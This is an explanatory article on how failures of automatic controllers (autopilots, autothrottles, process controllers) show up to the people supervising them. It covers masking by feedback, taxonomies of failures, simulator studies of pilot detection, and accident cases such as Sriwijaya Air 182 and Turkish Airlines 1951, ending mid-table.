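# How Failures of Automatic Controllers Appear to the People Supervising Them

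## What a controller failure is and what it takes to recognise one

An automatic controller is a device or program that reads measurements and acts on a machine or process to reach a goal. Controllers keep airliners at their cruising altitude, regulate temperatures and pressures in power stations and chemical plants, steer cars along motorways and, more recently, carry out tasks on computers. Most have a supervisor, who may be a pilot, plant operator, driver or user, and who watches the controller and has to step in when it fails. This arrangement is studied mainly in human factors, the discipline that examines how people work with machines. Researchers in the field usually speak of "automation" rather than controllers.

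Supervisors sometimes miss a controller's failure or mistake it for something else. This depends partly on human attention and partly on the failure itself and how much of it the supervisor can see.

### The feedback loop and the person outside it

Take a tank of liquid that a plant has to keep at 80 °C. A thermometer measures the temperature. The controller subtracts the reading from the target, which engineers call the set-point, and from the difference works out how far to open a steam valve. More steam warms the tank, the thermometer gives a new reading, and the cycle starts again. This is a feedback loop. It has a goal, a measurement, a correction and an actuator, meaning the part that physically acts on the process (here the valve). With r for the set-point and y for the reading, the error is e = r − y, and a common rule for the correction is:

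u(t) = K₁ e(t) + K₂ ∫ e(t) dt

The first term opens the valve in proportion to the present error. The second adds up past errors, so the valve keeps moving until the error is gone. The result, u, is the control effort, or how strongly the controller is acting. The constants K₁ and K₂ set how sharply the controller reacts.

An autopilot that holds altitude has the same four parts, but an altimeter replaces the thermometer, and the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, replaces the valve. A second layer usually sits above such a loop. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) likens the continuous loop to a human skill and the layer above it to rule-following. When certain conditions hold, the upper layer starts an action or gives the loop a new set-point or mode. A mode is a setting that determines which goal and rules the controller is following. Airliners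 acquired these layers one at a time. NASA's *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit* dates autopilots to 1914, automatic throttles to 1945 and the flight management computer, which supplies the targets for an entire route, to 1983.

A supervisor works outside the control loop, setting the goal and reading the displays while the machine makes the moment-to-moment corrections. Engineers call this supervisory control. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves an operator two general kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. NASA adds a third between them, because a pilot must also understand what the automation is doing, and active monitoring does not guarantee that. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites laboratory work by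 Wickens and Kessel in which people who no longer controlled a system themselves reacted to its failures more slowly and less accurately.

### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a part, such as a biased sensor or a weakened actuator. A failure occurs when the system no longer does what its users need. Either can happen without the other. A plant with three thermometers can lose one and carry on, which is a fault without a failure. As an example of a failure without a fault, van Paassen and colleagues describe a device on an airliner that lost a door plug, a panel in the side of the cabin. The device worked as designed, opening the cockpit door when the cabin lost pressure, but its designers had not foreseen that the door would slam into a lavatory door and block it.

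"What its users need" is a loose standard. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, gives the usual definition of failure, that performance falls short of a widely accepted standard or expectation, and then asks who sets the expectation and whether the system includes the people and organisation around the machine. Hospitals that combine several health monitors, each in working order, can end up with staff who have stopped responding to alarms. Whether that is a failure of the automation depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The boundary matters less to the supervisor. An engineer may treat sensors and actuators as separate from the controller, but van Paassen and colleagues point out that operators care about functions, and that any loss of support or erroneous behaviour looks to them like a failure of the automation.

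### Three steps and a deadline

Before a supervisor can rescue a failing system, three things have to happen. The supervisor notices that something is wrong, diagnoses it well enough to act on, and chooses an action. Each step takes time, and the total has to fit inside the time that the failure allows:

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(choose) < t(harm)

Here t(harm) is the time from the start of the failure to the last moment when an action can still prevent damage. That moment comes before the damage because machines respond with a delay. For example, a hot tank keeps heating for a while after somebody shuts the valve.

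The time a supervisor has to respond to a failure varies widely. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* studies failures that the car does not announce, and sorts them by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. A car one metre from the edge of the road and drifting towards it at half a metre per second gives the driver two seconds. A tank twenty degrees below its limit and warming by half a degree a minute gives the operator forty minutes. The driver's success depends almost entirely on noticing the failure, since the remedy (steering back) is obvious. The plant operator has time to notice but may still spend the forty minutes on the wrong diagnosis.

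Diagnosis has to go far enough to separate the causes that call for different actions, which may not require finding the broken part. If every plausible cause of an altitude deviation has the same remedy, to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, diagnosis takes almost no effort. It becomes demanding when the same symptom can come from two causes and the action that fixes one is useless or harmful for the other.

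### When a failure is recognisable

A failure is recognisable, or legible, if the sequence of readings, sounds and movements the supervisor can observe differs from every sequence that normal operation produces, early enough to leave time for the remaining steps. An unrecognisable failure may also differ eventually, but too late for the supervisor to complete those steps.

The word "every" makes the condition strict. A steam valve that usually stands 40% open may be at 70% because its controller has failed or because a delivery of feedstock is cold. The reading is unusual but not abnormal, and an operator can conclude little from it unless a second display shows the feed temperature. The words "can observe" also matter, because a supervisor can't use a value that the computer records but doesn't display, or a display that nobody has time to look at. In practice, the collection of normal patterns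 exists only as somebody's training and experience, so a veteran may recognise a failure that a newcomer would miss.

A silent failure, one that the system does not announce, can still be recognisable, as when a driver sees the lane marking slide under the bonnet. An alarm does not make a failure recognisable if it comes late, or if it sounds so often in normal operation that people cannot use it to tell when something has failed.

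Aviation has a rough practical test for this in the questions named after Earl Wiener: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, gives a version with a fourth, "how did I get here". Wiener's questions come from the 1980s, when he spent three years studying crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then a highly automated aircraft. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reported that the pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

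The questions line up fairly well with the three steps. A supervisor who cannot say what the controller is doing now has little chance of noticing that it is doing the wrong thing. Explaining why it is doing that is the diagnosis. Predicting what it will do next gives an idea of how much time is left and what will follow if nobody intervenes. Barshi and colleagues apply the test to the 737 MAX accidents and argue that the pilots could answer neither the first question nor the last. They also observe more generally that when a condition the pilot cannot see determines which of two responses an input will produce, the machine looks random from the cockpit, even though its designer could predict every movement.

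The questions are an incomplete test because they cover only the controller, and a supervisor may answer them all correctly while the fault is in the data. "It is climbing, because we are below the target altitude, and it will level off when we reach it" answers every question, but relying on that answer is dangerous if the altimeter is wrong.

### What should count as an automation failure

The definitions above follow one side of a published debate among human factors researchers. Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, and Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, began the debate with *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023). They argued that experimenters used definitions either so narrow or so broad that nobody could tell which failures fairly tested a theory about human performance. After reviewing three aviation events that did not fit the narrow definition,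 they proposed a taxonomy of failure mechanisms. They later explained that a mechanism is a characteristic pattern in how parts, software, controllers and people work badly together, distinct from the event that triggers it and from the way operators respond.

*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) reproduces the whole scheme. The table below summarises the scheme's three main classes alongside the nearest classes in a rival scheme by van Paassen and colleagues, following Skraaning and Jamieson's own comparison.

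| Skraaning and Jamieson | What goes wrong | Nearest class in van Paassen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The controller's own hardware, programming, logic or power supply gives out, and its output is missing or wrong | Basic failure |
| Systemic failure | The parts interact badly: a bad sensor feeds a sound controller, two controllers work against each other, or a controller runs outside the conditions its designers assumed | Design-induced failure and part of systemic failure; bad sensors count as basic |
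| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The supervisor cannot follow or direct the controller, because of hidden modes, misleading support or blocked actions | Coordination failure and part of systemic failure |

A fourth group, for human and organisational slips such as faulty set-up or inadequate training, stands apart from these.

Two entries in the scheme directly concern recognition. The first, a systemic mechanism, is a controller that keeps working while hiding the failure of a component. Randall Mumaw, a specialist in cockpit automation, replied to the article with a collection of aviation incidents. One of them, Air Transat Flight 236, illustrates this mechanism. Another, Aeroflot Nord Flight 821, led Skraaning and Jamieson to extend the entry to controllers that compensate for unusual control conditions until somebody disengages them. The second entry, an interaction breakdown,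 is a design based on unrealistic assumptions, for instance that the failures its designers defined in advance will always be recognisable.

Van Paassen and colleagues classify failures by how person and machine interact, basing their categories on Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skill, rules and knowledge. A basic failure resembles a slip of skill, in which the intended action is right but a part fails. A design-induced failure resembles a misapplied rule. Coordination failures arise when person and machine work from different information, or when the machine moves too fast to follow, as when a car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there and the driver has no quick way to override it. In systemic failures, several automatic functions interfere with one another or compete for the operator's attention. Van Paassen and colleagues judge success by whether people can still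 realistically control the outcome. They allow an exception for functions whose failure has minor consequences, or where the controller is very reliable and works in a closed, well-understood setting. Their example is digital engine control, which no pilot could improve on by hand. The exception is sensible, and it limits the demand for recognisable failures to cases where the supervisor really is the safeguard.

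Mumaw himself thinks the sorting misses the point. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), he argues that the main job of human factors is to specify what the interface conveys, both when automation fails and when it performs as designed but the flight still ends badly. He lists what a crew should be able to see: the automation's state, its current targets, its limits in reaching them, whether it is nearing an operational boundary, whether its data are valid, whether its behaviour is reasonable in the circumstances, and how to intervene. This list is close to Wiener's questions, with the missing question about data added.

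In a 2024 rejoinder to fifteen commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson called Mumaw's focus self-limiting and reactive, and argued that researchers should find out which mechanisms recur before designing remedies. Mumaw's list is closer to what a supervisor needs, but Skraaning and Jamieson also have a point, because nobody would think to display data validity without first learning that controllers can act on bad data even when they are working properly.

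The taxonomy does not rank failures by how hard they are to recognise. Shayne Loft asked in his commentary how hidden flaws in a controller's logic (systemic) differ from hidden modes (interaction breakdown). The answer was that designers usually create hidden modes on purpose and logic flaws by accident. This difference matters to an engineer but not to the person watching the display. Skraaning and Jamieson say that they did not group mechanisms by their effect on operators, and they concede that evidence of different effects is still missing. Chiou also questioned the taxonomy's use of exclusive columns. An operator who does not understand a controller may have had poor training or an interface that made learning impossible, and the choice of column can influence which is blamed. She would prefer labels that overlap.

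### What the two sides agree on

The rejoinder also lists points of agreement. Describing failures through mechanisms appears useful, close reading of real incidents is a good way to find new ones, and researchers have neglected systemic failures. The agreement with the widest consequences is that the failures researchers stage in laboratories lack variety and do not represent what operators meet at work.

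The best numbers come from research on road vehicles. Kanaan and Donmez, whose review Skraaning and Jamieson quote at length, started from 164 studies of driving automation and placed 93 failure events in the taxonomy. They counted 82 studies of unexpected or hidden modes and 22 of takeovers that an elementary failure could explain, with some overlap. Two studies used a systemic failure. The studies covered a narrow range of failures, but they concentrated on unexpected or hidden modes rather than the sudden, unexplained loss of function that Skraaning and Jamieson had suspected nearly all experiments relied on.

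Loft described a further weakness, which he also found in his own work. Participants typically face a fixed number of failures at random times, so they can learn only how often the automation fails. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability depended on context, and experienced people could predict when they would have to intervene. Experiments with random failures can measure how fast somebody notices a failure, but they are a poor guide to diagnosis because the failures have no cause that a participant could work out.

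No commentator defended the usual practice, which Skraaning and Jamieson found conspicuous. The practice's defenders may not have replied to an article that criticised it, but several of the commentators had run such experiments themselves. The commentators showed no similar agreement on what a classification is for, or on how far existing results apply to real operations.

Skraaning's group at Halden in Norway has begun to stage systemic failures, the neglected kind, in a simulator. Skraaning describes a compact simulator of a small nuclear reactor in which operators work alone through scenarios where controllers mask process failures, act on their goals without information about those failures, or work against each other. The group aims first to establish whether systemic failures impair human performance, and then to test remedies. A conference programme from IFE (2024), the institute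 that runs the laboratory, lists a second experiment in the series for May 2025.

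## Controllers that hide a fault by correcting for it

Masking occurs when a controller's corrections remove the signs that would let somebody notice a fault. The Halden group stages this in its simulator. A controller can mask a fault even when it is working correctly, because it is designed to cancel disturbances and corrects for a fault in the equipment it controls as it would for any other disturbance.

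### From the temperature to the valve

Take the tank again, with its target of 80 °C, and suppose that once things have settled the temperature is proportional to the valve opening:

T = G × u

T is the temperature in °C, u is the valve opening in per cent, and G is the gain, the number of degrees each per cent of opening adds. When the gain is 2, the controller holds 80 °C by keeping the valve 40% open.

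Over a month, scale builds up in the heating coil and the gain falls to 1. If the valve were fixed at 40%, the tank would cool to 40 °C, an obvious drop. With the controller running, the valve keeps opening until the error is gone, at 80% (1 × 80 = 80), and the temperature display shows the same number as before. The fault now appears in the control effort rather than the output, and people who watch the output often don't watch the control effort.

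This works only while the valve can open further. Holding the target takes an opening of 80/G, which reaches 100% when the gain falls to 0.8. Below that gain the controller is saturated, meaning that its output is at its limit and it cannot correct any further. At a gain of 0.75, the valve is fully open and the tank settles at 75 °C. By then the coil has lost more than 60% of its gain, but the temperature has dropped by 6%. An operator who sees 75 °C will probably look for something that went wrong in the past hour, although the fault began weeks earlier.

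Slow faults are the easiest for a controller to hide. Under the control rule given earlier, the valve moves steadily only while there is an error of e = (du/dt)/K₂. Suppose K₂ is set so that an error of one degree moves the valve by one percentage point a minute. If the scale forms over ten hours, the valve has to open by 40 points in 600 minutes, and the tank runs about 0.07 °C below target during that time. If the scale forms over a month, the tank runs only about 0.001 °C below target. A sudden loss of gain would produce a visible dip in temperature before the controller corrected for it. Controllers that also retune their own constants, like the adaptive flight control of the X-15 rocket plane, can compensate for even more.

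Besides the fault, the supervisor loses sight of how much heating capacity remains. At full opening, the clean coil could have heated the tank 120 degrees past its target. The scaled coil can manage only 20, so a cold delivery that used to be harmless may now be too much for it. The supervisor also cannot see how the tank will respond to manual control. If the operator switches to manual and sets the valve to the 40% that has always worked, the tank temperature will move toward 40 °C. Bainbridge (1983) describes how confusing this moment can be for an operator who is out of practice and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the system or from their own misjudged correction.

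If the gain is restored to 2 and the fault is instead a biased thermometer that reads 5 degrees too high, the display jumps to 85 °C. The controller then closes the valve until the display returns to 80 °C, which leaves the tank at 75 °C.

| Condition | Valve opening | True temperature | Displayed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, gain 2 | 40% | 80 °C | 80 °C |
| Gain 1 | 80% | 80 °C | 80 °C |
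| Gain 0.75, valve saturated | 100% | 75 °C | 75 °C |
| Gain 2, sensor reads 5 too high | 37.5% | 75 °C | 80 °C |

An operator who watched the valve would have had plenty of warning of the scaled coil. With the biased sensor, the valve moves by only 2.5 points, no more than a slightly warmer delivery would cause, and the display returns to normal. Watching control effort is therefore a good way to detect weakening equipment but does little to reveal bad measurements.

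### Autopilots at the end of their authority

In an aircraft, the output is the attitude and flight path, and the control effort is the deflection of the control surfaces. If an engine on the right wing loses thrust, the aircraft yaws and rolls to the right. An autopilot can cancel the roll by holding the ailerons, hinged surfaces on the wings, over to the left.

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost thrust on its outer right engine while cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the captain saw that the engine gauges were not responding but felt nothing unusual. The autopilot was steering with ailerons and spoilers (panels on the wing that rise to help the ailerons). It could not use the rudder, and it could apply only as much roll control as turning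 the control wheel about 22° would. For at least three minutes the crew dealt with the engine while the aircraft slowed. The captain then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft had already begun to bank slightly, and it now rolled over to the right and fell into cloud. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

The NTSB found that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control", according to the findings reproduced in This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*. The crew knew about the dead engine but did not see how much of its authority the autopilot was using to correct for it. They would have seen this if they had followed Boeing's training manual, which told pilots to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, in effect making the wheel a gauge of control effort.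 The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

Ice on the wings can produce the same sequence without any broken part. On 9 January 1997, Comair Flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer, was descending towards Detroit with a thin, rough layer of ice on its wings. The pilots had not switched on the wing de-icing equipment, probably because they did not perceive much ice, according to the investigators' conclusions in *Comair Findings*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's account of the accident, *Embraer EMB-120RT*, describes a shallow left turn that kept steepening. As the bank passed 23°, the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right, against the roll, but the bank continued to increase. Beyond 45°, the stall warning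 came on and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft then rolled rapidly to 140°, and all 29 people on board died.

Two FAA circulars address this problem, and Van den Eijkel (2023) quotes both in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, a master's thesis from Delft. One asks designers of large aircraft to consider whether the autopilot could mask a hazard. The other advises pilots of smaller aircraft to consider not using the autopilot when any ice is visible. The thesis points out that neither circular tells pilots what to watch if the autopilot stays on.

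### Sriwijaya Air 182

Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, a Boeing 737-500, crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta on 9 January 2021, killing all 62 people on board. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, published its final report in November 2022, and AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* (2022) reproduces much of the analysis. The trouble began when a thrust lever stuck, and two controllers compensated for it.

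The autothrottle on a 737 sets engine power by moving the thrust levers. On one flight, as the aircraft climbed through about 8,100 feet in a right turn, the autothrottle began to reduce power. Friction or binding somewhere in the mechanism held the right lever in place, so the autothrottle compensated by pulling the left lever further back. The speed settled at about 238 knots and the climb rate at about 2,000 feet a minute, which investigators thought were close to the values the pilots had selected. Anyone checking speed and climb rate would have seen nothing wrong while the difference in power between the two engines grew.

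The uneven thrust pushed the aircraft to the left, and the autopilot countered with right aileron. At 07:39:40, a minute after the left lever started to move, the control wheel was turned about 19° to the right and the aircraft was still banking 15° to the right. Nineteen seconds later the wheel was still at 19.2°, but the aircraft was banking 24° to the left. The autopilot had reached its limit, like the valve at 100%, and the left engine was still losing power.

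The deflected wheel was in plain view and should have alerted the crew, because it would normally have returned to the centre once the turn was under way. But it was turned to the right, and the pilots had asked for a right turn. KNKT thought this may have strengthened their belief that all was well, an instance of confirmation bias.

A warning sounded when the aircraft had banked 37° to the left. The captain disconnected the autopilot, which removed the correction, and turned the wheel left for four seconds, which steepened the roll. KNKT suggests that he may have felt the wheel deflected to the right and, without having checked the attitude display, concluded that the aircraft was rolling too far to the right. If so, he mistook the autopilot's correction for the aircraft's actual roll.

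Masking explains why the crew missed the problem in the first minute better than why they missed it in the last few seconds before the warning. At 07:39:48 the wings were level when the aircraft should have been turning, and from then on the attitude displays showed the deviation. The warning came 15 seconds later. KNKT judged that the pilots had enough time to notice the deviation, and pilots who flew the scenario in a simulator did recognise it. According to FlightGlobal's summary of the report, the accident crew were making routine calls and settings as they passed 10,000 feet and neared their assigned altitude. Cloud may also have hidden the horizon.

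### A monitor for control effort that acted late

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737-300, -400, and -500 Series Airplanes* (2000) had already ordered a new autothrottle computer for this family of aircraft after reports of thrust levers slowly separating in flight. The accident aircraft also had a cruise thrust split monitor, which disconnects the autothrottle when the engines' calculated thrust differs and the autopilot is using a good deal of spoiler to control the roll. The designers included spoiler use because it measures control effort, which is where a fault shows up when feedback is correcting for it.

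Boeing later calculated that the spoiler deflection at 07:39:40 was 3.7°, above the monitor's 2.5° threshold. The autothrottle should have disconnected then. It disconnected at 07:40:10, after the autopilot was off and just as somebody turned the wheel further than the autopilot could have. The avionics engineer Peter Lemme argues in Satcom Guru's *SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy* (2022) that a timely disconnection would have left the autopilot with spare control authority, and that the crew would not have lost control.

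KNKT suspected, by elimination, that the monitor was receiving a spoiler reading that was too low. The monitor had been late in the same way on a flight in March 2020, when the aircraft carried a different autothrottle computer, and a review of the monitor's logic found no fault. Of the monitor's inputs, only the spoiler signal would have changed when the wheel moved past the autopilot's limit. The evidence is good but circumstantial, because the flight recorder did not store spoiler positions and Boeing's calculation assumed normal rigging (the mechanical adjustment of the controls). KNKT could not establish why the reading would have been low.

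The FAA has since acted on both possibilities. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2022) ordered repeated tests because the autothrottle computer might not detect a failed spoiler sensor. A later rule for the 737-300 and -400, also titled *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, addresses the possibility that rigging tolerances could keep the spoilers from ever reaching the deflection at which the monitor engages, so the monitor could fail to engage even with every part within tolerance.

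The airline had also missed the fault. Flight data showed seven earlier lever splits on this aircraft. Satcom Guru reports that in five of them the right lever came free on its own and neither pilot noticed. On 15 March 2020 the first officer found that the aircraft would not turn right, disconnected the autopilot and flew by hand. The captain then discovered the left lever at idle. The same captain commanded the accident flight ten months later. On 7 January 2021, two days before the crash, another crew noticed that the fuel was out of balance and only then saw the lever split. Neither of these two crews filed a report.

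Maintenance records contained 65 pilot reports of autothrottle trouble since 2013, but none mentioned a lever split, so nothing in them directed the engineers to the lever mechanism. Cleaning connectors made up 48% of the repairs, and engineers usually stopped once the built-in test showed no faults.

### Do pilots notice more when they fly by hand?

Van den Eijkel suggests that a pilot flying China Airlines 006 by hand would have noticed the growing effort, and borrows an example from the psychologist Donald Norman, who imagined a pilot wondering aloud why he keeps correcting more and more. The idea is appealing because a person who supplies the control effort should know how large it is. Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*.

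Twenty airline pilots flew a moving-base simulator set up as a Piper Seneca, a small aircraft with two propellers. The researchers told them the study was about the simulator's realism and asked them to talk as if to a co-pilot, calling out anything odd. Each pilot faced two problems, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The researchers mixed in four other flights as distractions and balanced the order between pilots. The autopilot controlled pitch and roll but not the rudder or throttles. The control column was back-driven, so it moved with the autopilot's inputs.

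In one scenario the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. The autopilot held the heading by gradually turning the column 30° to the right. The manifold pressure gauge, which indicates engine power, started to fall at once and reached its lowest value after about 14 seconds. In the other scenario ice made the nose rise and weakened the elevator. The autopilot compensated by pushing the column forward, and after 92 seconds the column reached its stop. If the pilot did nothing, the aircraft then stalled. No instrument showed the icing directly, and there was no trim indicator.

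| Scenario | Mean detection time on autopilot (range) | Mean detection time by hand (range) | Main first cue on autopilot | Main first cue by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 20.4 s (9–39) | 20.75 s (8–42) | Manifold pressure, 13 of 20 | Aircraft motion or the need to correct it, 13 of 20 |
| Icing | 77.7 s (52–95) | 69.8 s (37–92) | Column movement, 12 of 20 | Repeated need to trim nose-down, 20 of 20 |

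Flying by hand made no difference for the engine failure. With the autopilot on, five of the remaining pilots first noticed the falling airspeed and two first noticed the aircraft's movement. Nobody mentioned the column, although 13 pilots had their hands on it. The airspeed gauge showed the failure sooner than the column, which had turned only about 10° by the time the average pilot spoke up, assuming it turned at a steady rate.

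Pilots noticed icing about eight seconds sooner on average when flying by hand than on autopilot. The researchers call this difference marginally significant (p = 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05), but with twenty pilots it is far from conclusive. The late detections are stronger evidence, since eight pilots on autopilot noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. The stall also limited the slowest detection times by alerting anyone who had not yet noticed the problem, so the difference in means probably understates the delay on autopilot.

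The two late detections by pilots flying manually count against the idea that manual flying keeps a pilot informed. These pilots seem to have pushed forward or trimmed without noticing. A person holding an aircraft level is also a feedback controller, and can hide a fault from himself by correcting for it. Other pilots guarded against this by briefly releasing the column to see what the aircraft would do.

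The pilots also noticed that something was wrong well before they understood the cause. Every pilot diagnosed the engine failure correctly, but only six named icing as a plausible cause. The rest tended to suspect a runaway trim motor, a jammed elevator or a shift of cargo or passengers, all of which would also require steady pressure on the column.

The pilots in the experiment were flying an unfamiliar type, which probably made odd behaviour harder to spot, but they were also in a simulator, where people expect trouble. The engine scenario was a weak test of masking because the autopilot left the yaw uncorrected, and the pilots had a reason to watch the speed since they worked the throttles themselves. On a large jet, alerts would normally accompany problems like these.

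### Why the older experiments disagree

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared people who control a system with people who monitor it, and have reached opposite conclusions. Gawron reviews the main studies in *Is Something Wrong?* (2019). Kessel and Wickens used a joystick task and found an advantage for the people in control. Participants followed a moving target, and the experimenters changed without warning how the system responded to the stick.

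Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by Pilots of System Failures during Instrument Landings*, found the reverse with 15 professional pilots landing a simulated airliner in very poor visibility. Pilots took longer to detect a failure in an axis they were flying by hand, and these were the only failures that anyone missed altogether. Workload was lowest when the pilot only monitored and highest when the pilot was in the control loop. (Gawron's review gives the workload result the other way round, but the original abstract is clear.)

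According to van den Eijkel and colleagues, Ephrath and Young (1981) found in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* that active controllers were quicker than passive monitors to notice a change of dynamics in a simple tracking task, but slower to notice heading and pitch deviations in a simulator of a large jet.

In 1981, the engineer William Rouse proposed a way to reconcile the conflicting findings, which Gawron finds very plausible. Controlling a system by hand helps people detect a failure if it gives them cues to the failure and the workload leaves them enough attention to use those cues. Otherwise, it only adds to the workload. The joystick task met both conditions, because it was simple and the failure changed the response to the stick. Landing an airliner by hand in fog took most of a pilot's attention, and the failure appeared as a deviation on the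 instruments, which a pilot who was only monitoring had time to look for.

The Delft results fit this account reasonably well. Pilots could feel the icing almost entirely through the column, and hand flying had the advantage. The engine failure showed on a gauge, and neither hand flying nor automatic flight had an advantage. But this explanation was made after the fact, since the older experiments differed in task, workload and type of failure. None of these studies varied only the location of the cue.

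It is also unclear what the hand contributes. Kessel and Wickens first attributed the advantage to the feel of the stick, then removed the stick's resistance and found that detection did not suffer. Their participants could still sense where their hand was and knew what they had just commanded. Kessel and Wickens later showed that mental arithmetic interfered with detection by people who were monitoring, while a second tracking task interfered with detection by people at the controls, so the two groups seem to have been using different evidence.

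### Controls that move with the autopilot

Back-driven controls give a monitoring pilot some of the evidence that a pilot flying by hand would have. In the icing scenario on autopilot, 13 of the 20 pilots kept their hands on the column, and 11 of them caught the problem before the stall. One of the other seven pilots did. Van den Eijkel and colleagues report a 23-second advantage for hands on the column, which van den Eijkel's thesis shows is the difference between medians of 69 and 92 seconds (p = 0.008). This effect is larger than any the experiment found between manual and automatic flight. But the pilots chose where to put their hands, and those who held the column may have been more watchful anyway.

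Some crews had adopted the same habit on their own. AIN's *Icing and autopilot related incidents* (2009) describes another Comair Embraer, cruising in icing conditions over Florida in March 2001. The autopilot kept trimming the nose up as the speed fell, then suddenly disconnected, and the aircraft lost 7,000 feet. AIN adds that investigators learned Comair's pilots were used to resting a leg against the trim wheel to feel it turn.

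Sriwijaya 182 also had back-driven controls. Its thrust levers moved with the autothrottle and its wheel with the autopilot, but the crew apparently recognised neither sign. Pilots in the investigators' simulator sessions also overlooked the separated levers until they scanned the engine instruments. A moving control shows which way the controller is pushing and how hard, but to recognise a fault, a pilot also has to know how hard it should be pushing at that moment. That is easy in level cruise, where a column has no normal reason to creep steadily forward, and harder in a turn. Most aircraft still have back-driven controls, according to van den Eijkel and colleagues, but newer models are moving to electronic controls that stay still while the autopilot flies, so a pilot holding them would not feel its corrections.

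## Controllers that act correctly on wrong data or in an unexpected mode

The tank with the biased thermometer settled at 75 °C because its controller applied its rule correctly to a false reading. An airliner's controllers switch between many rules, so even when the data is right, the pilots may believe that a different rule is in force. In both cases the controller follows its own rules, and a mechanic who tests it afterwards may find nothing to repair.

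### Modes and how a cockpit shows them

An autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb or descent in vertical speed mode, keeps the aircraft level in altitude hold, and follows radio signals to the runway in approach mode. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes Boeing researchers who say a typical airliner has about 25 modes, covering thrust, direction and vertical path.

Pilots select many modes by pressing a button, but others start automatically when certain conditions hold. For example, as an aircraft climbs towards a selected altitude, its autopilot changes to a capture mode, which gradually levels the aircraft off, and then to altitude hold. The crew can follow these changes on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations along the top of each pilot's main display. On Boeing aircraft, a green box briefly surrounds a new entry.

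In mode confusion, the crew may think the controller is in a different mode from the one it is in, or they may know the mode but misunderstand what it does. If the aircraft then does something they did not expect, researchers call it an automation surprise. The cause can be trivial. In one report that Rosenkrans quotes, a DC-9 first officer cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. The pilots noticed when an alert sounded 250 feet above their assigned altitude. In another, a 737 flew through the wake of the aircraft ahead during a turn, and the roll mode changed from following the selected heading to following the pilot's control wheel. The crew did not notice until an air traffic controller corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

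### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to a false height reading.

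The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio echo from the ground. The autothrottle used the left one and would switch to the right one only if the left marked its own data as unusable. On the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and marked it as usable. Readings on the ground run from −2 to −6 feet, so no real flight produces −8, but the value was within the range the system was designed to handle. Investigators never found a single root cause for the false reading. Van Paassen and colleagues mention a different failure of data checks on Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, when electronics sent some values under the wrong label and the resulting errors were brief enough to get past the validation.

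The 737's autothrottle has a landing mode, "retard flare", which pulls the thrust levers back to idle just before touchdown and keeps them there. It starts when four conditions hold:

- the radio height is below 27 feet
- the flaps, which extend from the wings for slow flight, are out by more than 12.5 degrees
- the autothrottle is controlling speed
- the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one.

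The false reading met the first condition. While the aircraft flew level at 2,000 feet, only the fourth kept the landing mode from starting.

Air traffic control had turned the flight towards the runway late, which left it about 170 feet above the glide path, the sloping radio signal that leads down to the runway. The crew selected vertical speed mode and a descent of 1,400 feet a minute to reach the signal from above. This ended altitude hold and met the fourth condition. The levers moved to idle, as the crew would have expected, since the aircraft had to descend and slow down at the same time.

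The right autopilot was receiving the correct height from the right altimeter. It followed the glide path and raised the nose to maintain lift as the speed fell. The autopilot was still flying the approach while the other controller was landing the aircraft, and each was acting correctly on the data it had. Van Paassen and colleagues class the accident as a systemic failure for this reason.

| Time | Height and speed | What the crew could see | What a correct altimeter would have changed |
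|---|---|---|---|
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft, about 168 knots | Autothrottle label changes to RETARD, levers go to idle | Label reads MCP SPD (holding the selected speed); levers may still be at idle |
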